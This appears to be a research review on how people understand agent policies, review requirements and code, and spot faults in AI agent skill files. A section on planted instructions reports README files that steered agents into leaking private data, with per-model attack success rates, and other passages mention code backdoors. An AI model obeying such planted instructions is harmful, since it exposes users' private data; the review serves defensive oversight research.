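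The English in this experiment was much like that in the capture-the-flag experiment, with bullets and indentation in place of symbols, yet one group scored 93% and the other 45%. The participants, the games and the number of answers differed, so no single cause accounts for the whole gap. The most obvious difference is the question, since a person can answer "Will this car speed up now?" by checking a few conditions, while "Can this specification ever lead to a loss?" requires them to think of a case where it does.

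Booth and colleagues included some deliberately faulty agents so that participants had to read the rule and couldn't answer from common sense. For example, one driver's rule was to merge left when there was already a car on the left. Participants got full marks for predicting that this driver would merge, which would cause a crash, and were not asked whether it should.

Other comparisons have had mixed results about which form is best. Booth and colleagues describe an experiment on credit applications in which 51 non-experts did better with decision tables than with trees or written rules. They also describe two experiments in which trees did better than rules. These experiments measured different things, from accuracy to how understandable people felt a form was. By the 1970s, research on printed technical information had similarly concluded that no format was best for every purpose.

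*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) showed 20 people the behavior of a team of agents both as a summary of the whole team and as a set of graphs, one for each agent. They answered questions about coordination better with the summary. With the graphs, they had to work out how one agent's tasks fitted with another's. The graphs would presumably have worked better for a question about a single agent. A form seems to help when it brings together the facts needed to answer the question, so a general ranking of forms is hard to defend.

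### The forms that people prefer

People did not always prefer the form that helped them most, so a company can't rely on asking its reviewers which form they want. In the highway experiment, people rated simplified text as more useful than either the tree or the program, although the tree led to better predictions. They also viewed the explanation more favorably if the car in the opening video reached the finish line than if it crashed. The car followed the same policy in both videos, and the ending did not affect how well people predicted its behavior. In the capture-the-flag experiment, participants tended to prefer the English version but were no more accurate with it.

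Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, looked at differences within prose. They showed 29 people the path of an agent in a simulated search-and-rescue mission, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. People predicted the agent's next move, read an explanation, and predicted again. The explanation was one of four kinds:

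- template text that recited the rules behind the agent's decision, taken from a decision tree that imitated the agent
- prose that a language model wrote from those rules
- prose that a language model wrote from examples of the agent's behavior, without the rules
- prose by a human expert

Prose based on the rules worked about as well as the expert's prose. With it, the odds of a right answer were about 18 times as high as with the template text, 14 times as high as with prose based on examples, and 4 times as high as with no explanation. (Multiplying the odds by 4 turns a 50% chance into 80%.) If these ratios can be combined, people did worse with the template text or the prose based on examples than with no explanation, though with 29 people the estimates are rough.

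People's preferences only partly followed accuracy. They preferred the rule-based prose to the template, but showed no significant preference for it over the prose based on examples, which had helped them much less. They also preferred the expert's prose to the rule-based prose, though it had not helped measurably more. In interviews, some said they liked an explanation as much or more even though it didn't match what the agent was doing, because it could have been true of some other agent.

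Zhang and colleagues also asked people to mark statements that were false or illogical. The marks had no significant relation to which statements were actually false. The template text followed the extracted rules but was hard to use. The fluent version was much easier to use, but people generally didn't notice when it contained a mistake. This is a problem for anyone who wants a language model to describe a procedure to its reviewers.

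Surveys of people's impressions can't measure any of this. In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), for example, 12 people read two explanations and were asked of each, "Does this explanation make sense?" For each one, 75% said yes, and most of the others said yes after rereading it. This result is useful for judging the writing, but a wrong explanation can also make sense.

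### Language models as stand-in readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, especially if the participants have to be programmers. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, propose a substitute called the LINT score, which uses language models as the readers. It works like this:

1. One model reads a program and explains it in ordinary English. It may not go line by line or use programming jargon.
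2. Another model checks the explanation for jargon. If it finds any, the first model has to write a new explanation.
3. A further model sees only the explanation and a description of the programming language, and tries to rebuild the program.
4. Software runs the original and the rebuilt program and measures how similarly they behave, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical.

The rebuilding step runs five times, and the best result is the program's score. The score for a set of programs is the average of their individual scores. The reasoning is that a program must have been understandable if a version rebuilt from its plain-English description behaves the same way.

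Bashir and colleagues used GPT-4 to test the score on deliberately hard-to-read programs. For ten classic problems, such as sorting a list, the ordinary programs all scored 1 and the versions from a contest for unreadable code all scored 0. They also tested the score on 20 computer-written strategies for a video game. The rebuilt strategies chose the same action as the originals 94% of the time. Agreement fell to 87% when the researchers added lines that had no effect on behavior, and to 73% when they added more. A different strategy picked at random from the same set also matched 73% of the time, so the explanation no longer helped on this measure.

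The score therefore separates clear programs from cluttered ones. The test had no human readers, so it doesn't show whether the score agrees with them. Bashir and colleagues say that user studies should remain the gold standard, and warn that a model may have knowledge that a program's intended readers lack. It may also lack knowledge they have, if the programming language is unfamiliar to it. Extra knowledge becomes a bigger problem as models improve. A model much stronger than GPT-4 might rebuild programs that no person could follow, which would raise the score without any change in what people understand.

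A more basic problem for oversight is that the score measures whether a reader can recover what a program does, including its mistakes. The refund function with no currency check would score a perfect 1, because one model would explain that it approves requests when the amount is below 100 and another would write the same line from that explanation. The score would also barely fall if the explanation missed a backdoor. If a trigger changed one decision in a million, a rebuilt program without the backdoor would still match the original on 99.9999% of decisions.

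Experiments on small programs may also make English look more complete than it is. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) compares data-analysis scripts with the reports written about them, using 204 analyses by AI and 19 by people. Only about 64% of the decisions in the scripts could be recovered from the AI reports, and about 53% from the human ones. The decisions that reports mentioned matched the code about 92% of the time in AI reports and 85% in human ones. Between 7 and 9% of decisions were silent, meaning they were in the code but never stated in the report, so a person who reads only the report cannot question them.

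### From small policies to agent skills

The text in the highway experiment described a tree, and the car followed that tree regardless of how a reader understood the text. With a real prose skill, the outcome also depends on how the model interprets the text. None of these experiments included that source of error, so they probably overstate how easily people can predict an agent's behavior from prose.

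These experiments also leave out the main advantage of code, which is that people can run it. Participants could only read the program or formula. The closest thing to running it was the software in the experiment by Hurley and colleagues, which checked whether a participant's path obeyed the specification. It didn't search for a losing path, which a computer could have done easily on a small grid. So the results only cover reading, and a programmer with a test suite might do much better with code than the results suggest.

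The procedures in these experiments were also small. The trees behind the highway policies were at most four levels deep, and their descriptions averaged about 92 words. The capture-the-flag specifications had 17 to 49 symbols, and the later ones had 43 to 97. Within these ranges, length made no significant difference to accuracy. It would be rash to extend this result to a folder with several pages of instructions, two scripts and a policy document, where the reader has to remember page one while reading page five. People who miss a gap in a 30-symbol specification seem unlikely to find one in a longer procedure.

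Participants also knew exactly what counted as a failure, because Blue had to win and the rules of the game determined whether it had. The shop has never written down everything it wants from refunds, so part of a reviewer's job is to notice when the procedure omits something the shop wants. A prediction task removes that part of the job, since a question about 90 dinars already suggests that currency matters.

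The invalid specifications in these experiments had the kind of gaps an honest author leaves, not flaws meant to deceive, and the participants knew that some specifications would be invalid. A reviewer who tends to stop at the first example that works would do even worse against a saboteur. Experiments that plant flaws in code and measure how often reviewers find them come closer to that situation.

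## Experiments on reading prose instructions

Software companies were reviewing requirements specifications, which describe in prose what a program should do, long before anyone wrote skills for AI agents. Reviewers look for faults in a specification before programmers start work. This is much like reviewing a SKILL.md file, because in both cases a person reads instructions that someone or something else will turn into behavior. Researchers began running controlled experiments on these reviews in the 1990s, using documents whose faults they had already counted.

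An author can leave something out, write something ambiguous, or plant something harmful on purpose. The requirements experiments cover omissions and ambiguities. Evidence about planted instructions is newer and much more limited.

### How many faults reviewers find

Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, tested 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications company, after running the same experiment with 48 graduate students. Participants looked for faults in two specifications, one for a car's cruise control (31 pages, 26 known faults) and one for a system that monitors the water level in a steam plant (24 pages, 42 known faults). All the known faults were unintentional. Each member of a three-person team read alone for up to two hours, and then the team met to agree on a list of faults.

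Some teams read however they liked, and others used a checklist. In the remaining teams, each member followed a scenario, a fixed procedure for finding one class of fault, such as missing functions. The overview of each document was in ordinary English, but the rest used a tabular notation, so the experiment only partly tested the reading of prose.

In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues had developers at NASA review specifications written in English for a cash machine, a parking garage and flight software. The researchers had added typical mistakes to the documents. The developers read in their usual way on the first day. On the second, they learned perspective-based reading, in which the reader takes the role of a tester, designer or user and produces something that person would need, such as a set of tests. In *Data Analysis of the First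 Two PBR Replications in Readers Project*, Fabbri, Maldonado and colleagues (2004) repeated the experiment with two groups of 18 Brazilian undergraduates, who used a checklist on the first day.

In this table, "directed reading" means scenarios or perspective-based reading. The figures are average detection rates.

| Experiment | Readers | Usual method or checklist | Directed reading |
|---|---|---|---|
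| Porter and Votta | teams of three professionals | 21% | 38% |
| Porter and Votta | teams of three students | 35% | 51% |
| Basili and colleagues, cash machine and garage | single professionals | 25% | 32% |
| Basili and colleagues, flight software | single professionals | 47% | 51% |
| Fabbri and colleagues | single undergraduates | 12% | 14% |

The NASA figures come from the second of two runs. Directed reading did better in every row, but readers still missed about half the faults or more.

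Checklists did not help the professionals at Lucent. Teams that used one found about 16% of the faults, compared with about 26% for teams that read as they liked, though each figure comes from only four inspections. Teams that used scenarios did better, even though the scenarios addressed only about half of the faults that the checklist covered. Giving each reviewer a narrow job and a way of doing it seems to help more than giving everyone the same long list of questions. This isn't settled, because an independent replication, *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997), got partly different results.

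Shape of Code's *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (2015), a blog post that reanalyzes the original data, also disputes the NASA result. It concludes that the new method made no noticeable difference to fault detection, but that the kind of document and the reading order did. People found more faults in the first document they read each day. They read the cash machine or garage document second on the first day and first on the second day, which would have made the new method look better on those documents. They read the flight software documents in the opposite order, which would have made it look worse.

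If the effect of order was about equal for both kinds of document, averaging the two gains cancels it out and leaves a gain of about 6 percentage points. Practice could still explain some of that gain, since everyone used the new method on the second day and there was no control group.

Working conditions may have mattered much more than the reading method. In NASA's first run, developers read 27-page flight software documents at their own desks, with phone calls and other interruptions, and found about 14% of the faults with either method. For the second run, the researchers shortened these documents, added a practice session and moved the work to a classroom. The new group found 47% with their usual method. The people and some details of the documents had also changed, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the quiet room, but a company that reviews skills between meetings would probably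 get results closer to the first run.

Adding readers helps too. Basili and colleagues simulated teams by combining the findings of three people at a time. With the usual method, one person found 25% of the faults in the cash machine and garage documents, and the simulated teams found 48%. Three people whose misses were independent would have found 57%, so some faults were evidently hard for everybody.

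Teams benefited from their members' separate readings, not from their discussions. At Lucent, teams first found 5.0% of the known faults in meetings, but they left off their final lists 6.7% that a member had already found alone. Members may have talked each other out of real faults or forgotten what they had seen.

### Omissions

Fabbri and colleagues recorded the type of each fault. Each percentage below is the chance that a student found a given fault, with both documents and both groups of students combined.

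| Type of fault | Checklist | Perspective-based reading |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 7% | 12% |
| Ambiguous information | 9% | 15% |
| Two sentences that contradict each other | 15% | 10% |
| A statement that can't be true | 25% | 29% |

Students using a checklist were more than three times as likely to notice a false statement as a missing one. They had little experience and were reading in a foreign language, so professionals would probably find more faults of every type. The comparison between types is more useful than the detection rates themselves, although some faults may have been harder to find for reasons other than their type.

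A reader can check a false statement against what they know, but to find an omission they have to think of something the page doesn't mention. Having more readers didn't fully solve this problem, since the 18 students in the first group together still missed 12 of the 37 faults in the cash machine document.

Perspective-based reading gives people a reason to think about what a document is missing, because they have to use it to make something. A reader in the tester's role writes tests for each requirement while answering five questions. One question is whether the test will "yield the correct value in the correct units". For the rule "approve refunds under $100", this question might well lead a reviewer to wonder about refunds in dinars, or they might write a test for $90 and confirm that the units are dollars without considering other currencies.

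The students found more omissions this way, 12% against 7%, but Fabbri and colleagues didn't establish that either method was better for particular types of fault. Reading as a tester also worked no better overall than reading as a designer.

Basili and colleagues and Fabbri and colleagues both found at most a weak relationship between a reader's years in the assigned role and the share of faults they found with perspective-based reading. At NASA, experienced people were more likely to return to their usual methods, and one said, "I reverted to what I normally do." But these experiments measured experience in software jobs, not the knowledge of customers that would help a reviewer find the fault in the refund rule.

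### Ambiguities

An ambiguous instruction has more than one reasonable meaning. If a skill tells an agent to accept returns "within 30 days", one reader may count from the date of purchase and another from the date of delivery, and neither notices a problem because the sentence seems clear to both. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001), in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*, warn that customers and developers can unknowingly disagree about a requirement in this way.

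In *An Empirical Investigation of the Defect Detection Capabilities of Requirements Specification Languages*, Kamsties, von Knethen and colleagues studied what happens to ambiguities in a specification when people work from it. They wrote a specification for a Tamagotchi, an electronic toy pet, that contained 38 ambiguities, 13 omissions and 6 contradictions. Student teams at two German universities each spent at least 100 hours turning it into a precise model, which in most cases a computer could run. The researchers then checked what had happened to each fault.

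Teams in Kaiserslautern could send questions to the specification's author, who played the customer. This table shows those teams' average results.

| What the team did with the fault | Ambiguities | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Reported it | 14% | 39% |
| Got it right without reporting it | 57% | 16% |
| Turned it into a different mistake, such as a wrong interpretation | 20% | 4% |
| Left it in the model | 9% | 21% |

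(The rows leave out different teams, and some faults fell outside what a model could express, so the columns need not add up to 100%.)

The teams usually guessed what the customer wanted when a requirement was ambiguous, but interviews showed that they often hadn't realized they were guessing. A reviewer who resolves an ambiguity without noticing it has no reason to report it, and even if the guess is right, the next reader may guess differently. Kamsties and colleagues found that one team could resolve an ambiguity without comment while another misread it and a third asked a question about it.

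Readers noticed omissions more often here than in the Brazilian experiment, partly because the researchers counted only omissions that a person could notice without knowing the subject. The missing exchange rate in the refund rule might count, but a missing rule about a country's consumer law would not.

The teams in Munich had less time and could not ask the customer anything until the end. They misinterpreted 37% of the ambiguities. Their situation resembled that of an agent that has to finish a task with nobody available to answer questions. The size of the difference between the universities is uncertain because the comparison included only three teams from each, and the teams used different modeling languages.

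The experiment also complicates the comparison between prose and code, because writing a formal model forces people to choose one meaning for an ambiguous sentence. Kamsties and colleagues had expected people to make this choice unconsciously. If a programmer implements "within 30 days" as 30 days from the date of purchase, the code is clear but may be wrong. A later reviewer who sees only the code won't see the ambiguous wording that might have prompted a question. Kamsties and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting the prose for ambiguities before anyone formalizes it.

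### Planted instructions

In the requirements experiments, people knew they were looking for faults. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice a planted instruction when they are reading for another purpose. The researchers planted instructions in README files, which introduce a software project and often explain how to install it. Agents also read these files when they set up software, and the planted instructions would make them leak private data.

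Fifteen people reviewed three files each. The researchers asked them to identify sentences that needed clarification, revision or removal to make the file clearer or more complete. None of them identified the planted instructions as suspicious. The reviewers noted nothing abnormal in 24 of the 45 reviews, commented only on grammar or awkward phrasing in 18, and expressed a vague unease about the content in 3.

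Kao and colleagues deliberately did not tell participants to look for security problems, because they wanted to know what people would notice during ordinary reading. The result therefore gives companies reason to doubt that someone will spot an attack while tidying up documentation, but it does not estimate what a security reviewer would find.

The participants were mostly graduate students, aged 23 to 30 and from a single European university. All had used README files, but the study did not recruit professional security engineers. None of the 15 participants noticed the instructions, but with so small a sample, that result is statistically compatible with up to about 18% of similar people noticing them. The study reports no false alarm rate for its human readers.

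Kao and colleagues describe testing warned reviewers as an important next step. A warning would probably raise the detection rate, but it could also raise the false alarm rate. The human auditors of AI research mentioned earlier were looking for sabotage and still missed many cases and raised many false alarms. But they were reading records of research, not instructions, so their results are only a rough guide to how warned readers of a skill might perform.

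Kao and colleagues did put the security question directly to language models. They asked six models whether each file was safe. On files with planted instructions, the models' detection rates ran from 0% to 90%:

| Model | Flagged among altered files | Flagged among sound files |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 0% |
| GPT o3 | 90% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 0% |
| GPT o3-mini | 30% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30% | 0% |
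| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 10% |

Models given the same question about the same kinds of file often differed on whether anything was wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a harder version of the test, no model flagged more than 30% of the altered files.

All the rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests that each set of files was small. If a set held ten harmless files, zero false alarms would still be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 26%, far too high for a registry where malicious skills are rare. The models tested are well behind those of late 2026, and the researchers used a deliberately simple prompt, so current systems may do considerably better.

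Another approach is to reorganize a skill before judging it. In *From Skill Text to Skill Structure*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to convert SKILL.md files into structured records of when a skill applies, its stages, and the actions it takes on which resources. Another model then rated 252 skills for six kinds of risk. Its performance was measured by F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct and has a maximum of 1. The average F1 score rose from 0.409 with the original text alone to 0.509 with the text and the structured record together.

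The gain resembles the benefit of scenarios for human reviewers, since both methods direct attention to particular features of a document. But the structured records need checking too. When people audited the records for 100 skills, they judged 83% to be supported by the original files, so a reviewer who read only the records would sometimes see claims that the skill's text doesn't support. The records are also meant to contain only what the text states, so they wouldn't add a currency check that the text omits.

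### When a correct reading gives a wrong prediction

A reviewer who finds every fault and understands every sentence may still not know what an agent will do, because the behavior also depends on the interpreting model and the context. Kao and colleagues measured part of this effect by giving four language models documentation that contained planted instructions and running each model 150 times in a simulated environment. They counted a run as a successful attack if the model called a function that would have leaked private data.

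The success rate ranged from 46% for the most resistant model to 79% for the least resistant. Kao and colleagues emphasize what the models have in common, and even the lowest rate is alarming. But the 33-percentage-point difference matters just as much to a reviewer, and with 150 runs per model it is much too large to be chance.

Suppose a reader spots the planted instruction, understands it perfectly and always predicts that the model will obey. This reader would be right 79% of the time about one model and 46% of the time about another, which is slightly worse than chance. Rereading the file would not improve the predictions, because the reader would need to know which model was going to use it. Even then, if a model obeys in about half of its runs, it is nearly impossible to predict a single run from the model's average alone.

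The surrounding software also changed the outcome. In another test, four complete agent systems all tried to carry out the planted instructions, but only Claude Computer Use completed every step from opening the file to sending the data. OpenDevin issued the right command, but its sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic. The README contained no information about the sandbox, so someone who read only that file could not have predicted the difference.

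Planted instructions may be an unusual case, because developers train models to refuse some harmful requests and models differ in how well they refuse them. Models might agree more often about a harmless instruction with one obvious meaning. The Tamagotchi experiment gives some reason to expect disagreement about ambiguous instructions, since teams of people with similar training and the same nine pages built models that behaved differently.

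If a company replaced the 46% model with the 79% model, an attack a reviewer missed would become much more likely to work, even though no file in the skill library had changed.

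## Code review experiments with planted flaws

A script does the same thing whichever language model calls it, so a reviewer who fully understands the code can usually predict what it will do. How often reviewers notice flaws in the code remains an open question.

Many software companies have a second developer read each change before it goes into the product, a practice called code review. To measure how well this works, researchers put known flaws into a short piece of code and ask developers to review it. Most of the flaws in the experiments below are vulnerabilities, mistakes that an attacker could exploit. The researchers modeled them on common honest mistakes and didn't disguise them, so the detection rates are poor evidence of how well reviewers would catch sabotage.

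### Asking reviewers to look for security problems

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, had 150 people review 160 lines of Java code that let users register for a website. Most of the participants were software engineers, and 65% said they reviewed code every day. The code had two flaws:

- When a database command failed, the program copied the whole command into an error log, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. Anyone who could open the log could read the password.
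- The program protected stored passwords with MD5, a hash function. A hash function turns a password into a string of characters, so that the site doesn't have to keep the password itself. MD5 has been considered broken for years, partly because it runs so fast that an attacker can try a great many guesses.

The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group only reviewed the code. The second also read a definition of a vulnerability and a statement that the researchers were interested in security issues. The other two groups received the same information and a security checklist, which had 22 questions for one group and only the 7 relevant to this code for the other.

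| Group | People | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Security instruction | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Instruction and 22-question checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Instruction and 7-question checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints 61% in the last cell, but 28 of 41 people is 68%.)

Counting both flaws together, people with an instruction found 54% of them and people without one found 12%, so the first rate is about four and a half times the second. Braz and colleagues report that the instruction made people eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

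That is still a very large effect for a few extra sentences of instruction. About four uninstructed reviewers, picked at random, would have the same chance of catching the MD5 flaw as one instructed reviewer. For the log flaw, it would take about 20, but this number is very rough because only one uninstructed person found that flaw.

Instructions also affect people who write code. Braz and colleagues describe earlier research in which 40 computer science students built a system for storing passwords. None of the students whose task description didn't mention security stored the passwords securely, while twelve of those given an explicit security instruction achieved at least some protection.

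Even so, more than half of the instructed reviewers missed the password in the log. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand had both found it, along with the use of MD5, so the flaw was not especially obscure.

### Why the checklists added little

Both checklists contained questions that pointed toward the two flaws, and the software warned people who left questions unanswered. The checklists still made no significant difference beyond the instruction. Checklists hadn't helped the professionals who reviewed requirements at Lucent either.

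The participants' explanations suggest why. Many who found the use of MD5 said they already knew it was weak, so they didn't need the checklist. Others had never heard of the weakness. A checklist can direct these people to the right line, but they will approve it if they think MD5 is a good choice. One participant described doing roughly this. A few participants ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review.

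The checklists did help some people. Of the 76 who received one, 32 considered it helpful, and several said it made them go back and notice what the program was writing to the log. But everyone in these groups had already been instructed to look for this sort of problem, so some of them would probably have gone back anyway.

With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of 10 or even 20 percentage points. The result is a good reason to start with the instruction, which takes less work, but a weaker reason to drop an existing checklist.

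### Missing input checks, before and after a warning

A program should check that the data it receives is safe and makes sense. A refund function that accepts an amount without looking at the currency, for example, skips this check. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether reviewers notice when such a check is missing. Each of the 146 participants received code for managing employees' vacations that contained one of two flaws.

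In one version, the program pasted the user's text directly into a database command, so an attacker could type something that the database would treat as part of the command. This flaw is called SQL injection, after the language used for such commands, and is a standard example in security textbooks.

In the other version, the program accepted a whole number without checking its range, so a user could benefit by entering a negative number. For instance, if a vacation system subtracts the requested days from an employee's balance, a request for minus five days adds five.

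The participants first reviewed the code without any mention of security. The researchers then told them that it contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and asked those who had missed it to look again.

| Result | SQL injection (80 people) | Unchecked number (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
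| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

(The paper's text gives 18% for the unchecked number in the first review, but its table shows 14 of 66 people, which is 21%.)

The warning helped 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection (46%), but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number (13%). Both flaws have the same cause, and the same kind of fix would remove either one. The main difference is that SQL injection has a well-known pattern that reviewers can recognize on sight, while finding the other flaw requires them to think of entering a negative number and work out what would happen.

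The missing currency check is much closer to the unchecked number. The line in the refund function looks normal and doesn't match any textbook pattern. A warning about security might not help at all, because many reviewers wouldn't think of currency as a security problem. The vacation experiment provides some evidence for this. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug that affected an unusual case, and 76 people found it in the first review, but nobody reported it after the warning. Some may have seen it and decided that it wasn't what the researchers wanted. Either way, asking for vulnerabilities did not improve the review in general.

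The vacation experiment had no group that reviewed the code again without a warning, so people may have found some of the flaws because they read the code twice rather than because of the warning. The registration experiment is better evidence that instructions matter because it compared separate groups that each reviewed the code once.

The warning was also always true, which made it stronger than any a company could honestly give. If a company told its reviewers that every change contained a vulnerability, it would usually be wrong, and they would presumably start ignoring the warning. Neither experiment tested what happens when people receive the same instruction every day for a year.

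Warnings may help much less when someone has deliberately made a flaw look ordinary. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) had 14 machine learning practitioners review code that defines a neural network. None noticed the backdoor before a warning, and only one did afterward.

### Not looking, not understanding and not knowing

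Reviewers in these experiments missed flaws for different reasons, and an instruction to look for security problems addresses only one of them.

Uninstructed reviewers who missed the password in the log most often said that they had been concentrating on something else, such as the structure or readability of the code. Those who found the SQL injection only after the warning mostly said that they had needed the reminder.

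This habit seems to be common. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, asked 182 code reviewers what kinds of issues they focus on. Only 9 mentioned security, but when asked about it directly, 111 said they always considered it. Some reviewers also think security is somebody else's job. One participant in the registration experiment wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." Nobody checks for security flaws if the assessors also assume that the code reviewers will do it.

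Other reviewers looked at the code but didn't understand what it would allow. Eight of those who missed the unchecked number said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. They stopped once they had found it, much as people in the capture-the-flag experiment may have stopped at the first winning plan. Others made a wrong assumption about code they couldn't see. One person who missed the use of MD5 explained, "I was expecting that this could be configured in another part of the software."

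People gave these explanations after learning the answer, and "I wasn't paying attention" could describe several different failures. Research on program comprehension, which studies how people read code, is better suited to distinguishing these failures.

Finally, some reviewers lacked the knowledge to recognize a flaw, and more attention doesn't help a person who sees a flaw and believes it is good practice. Lack of knowledge was the most common explanation for missing the use of MD5, both with and without the instruction. Some reviewers who never found the SQL injection also gave this explanation, and one wrote, "I didn't know that this was a vulnerability."

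Bad advice can make a lack of knowledge worse. In an experiment by Serafini and colleagues, *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), 76 people worked with a ChatGPT that the researchers had manipulated to recommend MD5. Warnings did not stop people from relying too much on the chatbot.

Of these problems, reviewers not knowing about a known flaw may be the easiest to solve with software. A simple program can find every occurrence of the name MD5, but no text search can tell whether a negative number makes sense in a vacation request. A company could therefore use software to look for the patterns that specialists already know and have its reviewers focus on what the inputs mean.

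### Experience and false alarms

Braz and colleagues cite an experiment published in 2013 that found human review fairly ineffective. The researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three types, including SQL injection. None found all seven, and developers with more experience were not necessarily more accurate.

The two newer experiments had similar results. Years of professional programming had no significant relationship with finding the flaws. People who said they actively thought about vulnerabilities when writing code did better on the vacation code and on the password in the log, and people who reviewed code often did better on the vacation code. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a company should ask potential reviewers what they habitually check for and give less weight to how long they have programmed professionally.

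In the registration experiment, reviewers who spent longer were more likely to find the password in the log, and those with longer interruptions were less likely to. The NASA developers who reviewed documents between phone calls also found few faults, though interruptions were not the only difference in that comparison.

In the 2013 experiment, developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. This complicates the case for warnings, because reviewers who catch more flaws may do so partly because they are more willing to raise doubts about anything.

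Neither of the newer experiments measured false alarms. Participants had to identify the planted flaw, so random complaints can't explain why the instructed groups did so much better. But the instruction may also have led them to complain about sound code. If it multiplied false alarms by four and a half, as it did correct detections, the share of correct flags would stay the same. In a registry where bad skills are rare, that share would already be low, and reviewers would have four and a half times as many flags to sort through.

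### Later experiments

In 2025 and 2026, nobody seems to have directly repeated either of the experiments by Braz and colleagues. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) came fairly close in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, where they had 32 practitioners review short Python files with planted faults. But they were testing whether labelling the code as AI-written changed how people read it, so they tracked eye movements and didn't count the faults people found.

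*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) measured what share of planted issues 29 developers found in small programs such as a to-do list and a tic-tac-toe game. Most developers reviewed two or three programs, starting in a different way each time. The planted issues included logic errors and documentation problems. When developers wrote a review from scratch, they found a median of 50% of the planted issues. Being able to run the programs and their tests did not make them reliable, although running a program can't reveal a misleading comment.

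For other reviews, the developers started from a ChatGPT draft that already listed 42% of the planted issues on average. The final versions also contained a median of 50%, so the developers found very few additional planted issues themselves. They mostly commented on the lines ChatGPT had flagged. The researchers suggest showing people an automated review only after they have finished their own, which would at least keep their reading independent.

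For the remaining reviews, the developers started from a draft that listed all the planted issues, and they usually kept every one. This doesn't establish that people recognize a flaw once somebody points it out, or that the hard part is finding it. Developers also kept about 7 of every 9 comments from ChatGPT, many of them on minor points, so they may have been accepting comments that sounded reasonable without checking them closely.

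### Small changes and real reviews

The code in the two experiments by Braz and colleagues was 137 to 160 lines long. Everything a reviewer needed was on one page, and the researchers had removed other design problems that might have distracted people. Real changes can be much larger. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) analyzed 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects and found that changes that alter more lines are more likely to contain a vulnerability. The experiments therefore don't closely resemble the larger changes, where good review is most needed.

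A real change also depends on code that the reviewer may never open. Respondents to Braz and Bacchelli's survey said they had trouble with third-party libraries and with security problems that arise only when parts of a program interact. Some pointed out that certain vulnerabilities don't show until the code runs. For these reasons, detection rates are probably lower in ordinary work than in the experiments.

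Other differences could mean that reviewers catch more flaws in practice than in these experiments. The participants were volunteers reviewing unfamiliar code, and missing a flaw had no consequences for them. Reviewers who know a product well and will have to repair it may read more carefully. They still miss flaws that are visible in the code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer's top five findings covered 64% of the bugs that people had identified only after merging a change.

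The scripts in an agent skill are often short, so these experiments may be a better guide to reviewing skills than to reviewing large software products. But a script like validate.py receives its inputs from an agent, so whether it ever gets a negative number or an amount in dinars depends on the customer, the prose instructions and the model interpreting them. A reviewer who decides that an input check is unnecessary because "the agent would never send that" is predicting how the model will behave, and can't confirm that prediction by reading the script.

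## Program comprehension research on why readers miss faults

The reviewers who explained why they had missed a flaw did so after learning what it was, whereas researchers in program comprehension study people while they read code. In a typical experiment, programmers read a few lines of code and say what the program will print, and the researchers compare their answers with the actual output. In some experiments, the researchers also record people's spoken thoughts, eye movements or brain activity.

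This measures simulatability, not fault detection, but reviewers who are wrong about what a program does can hardly judge whether it should do it.

### Reading from a guess and reading from the steps

In Ruven Brooks's 1983 model, a programmer starts with a guess about what a program does, then looks for familiar signs, called beacons, that confirm it. For example, a few lines that swap two values suggest that a program is sorting a list. If the expected signs are missing, the programmer changes the guess.

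In other models, readers start with individual lines and combine them into larger units. Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, describe reading from a guess as more efficient and say that programmers switch between the two methods. Experience also seems to matter. Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (2002), in *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers*, found that experienced programmers concentrated on the important parts of a simple program, while novices hardly distinguished between parts.

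*Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986) provides the best-known evidence that programmers build their understanding of a program up from its lines. Eighty professional programmers answered questions about short programs, and forty studied and modified longer ones. They first understood the control flow, the order in which the steps run. Later, what they understood best seemed to depend on their task.

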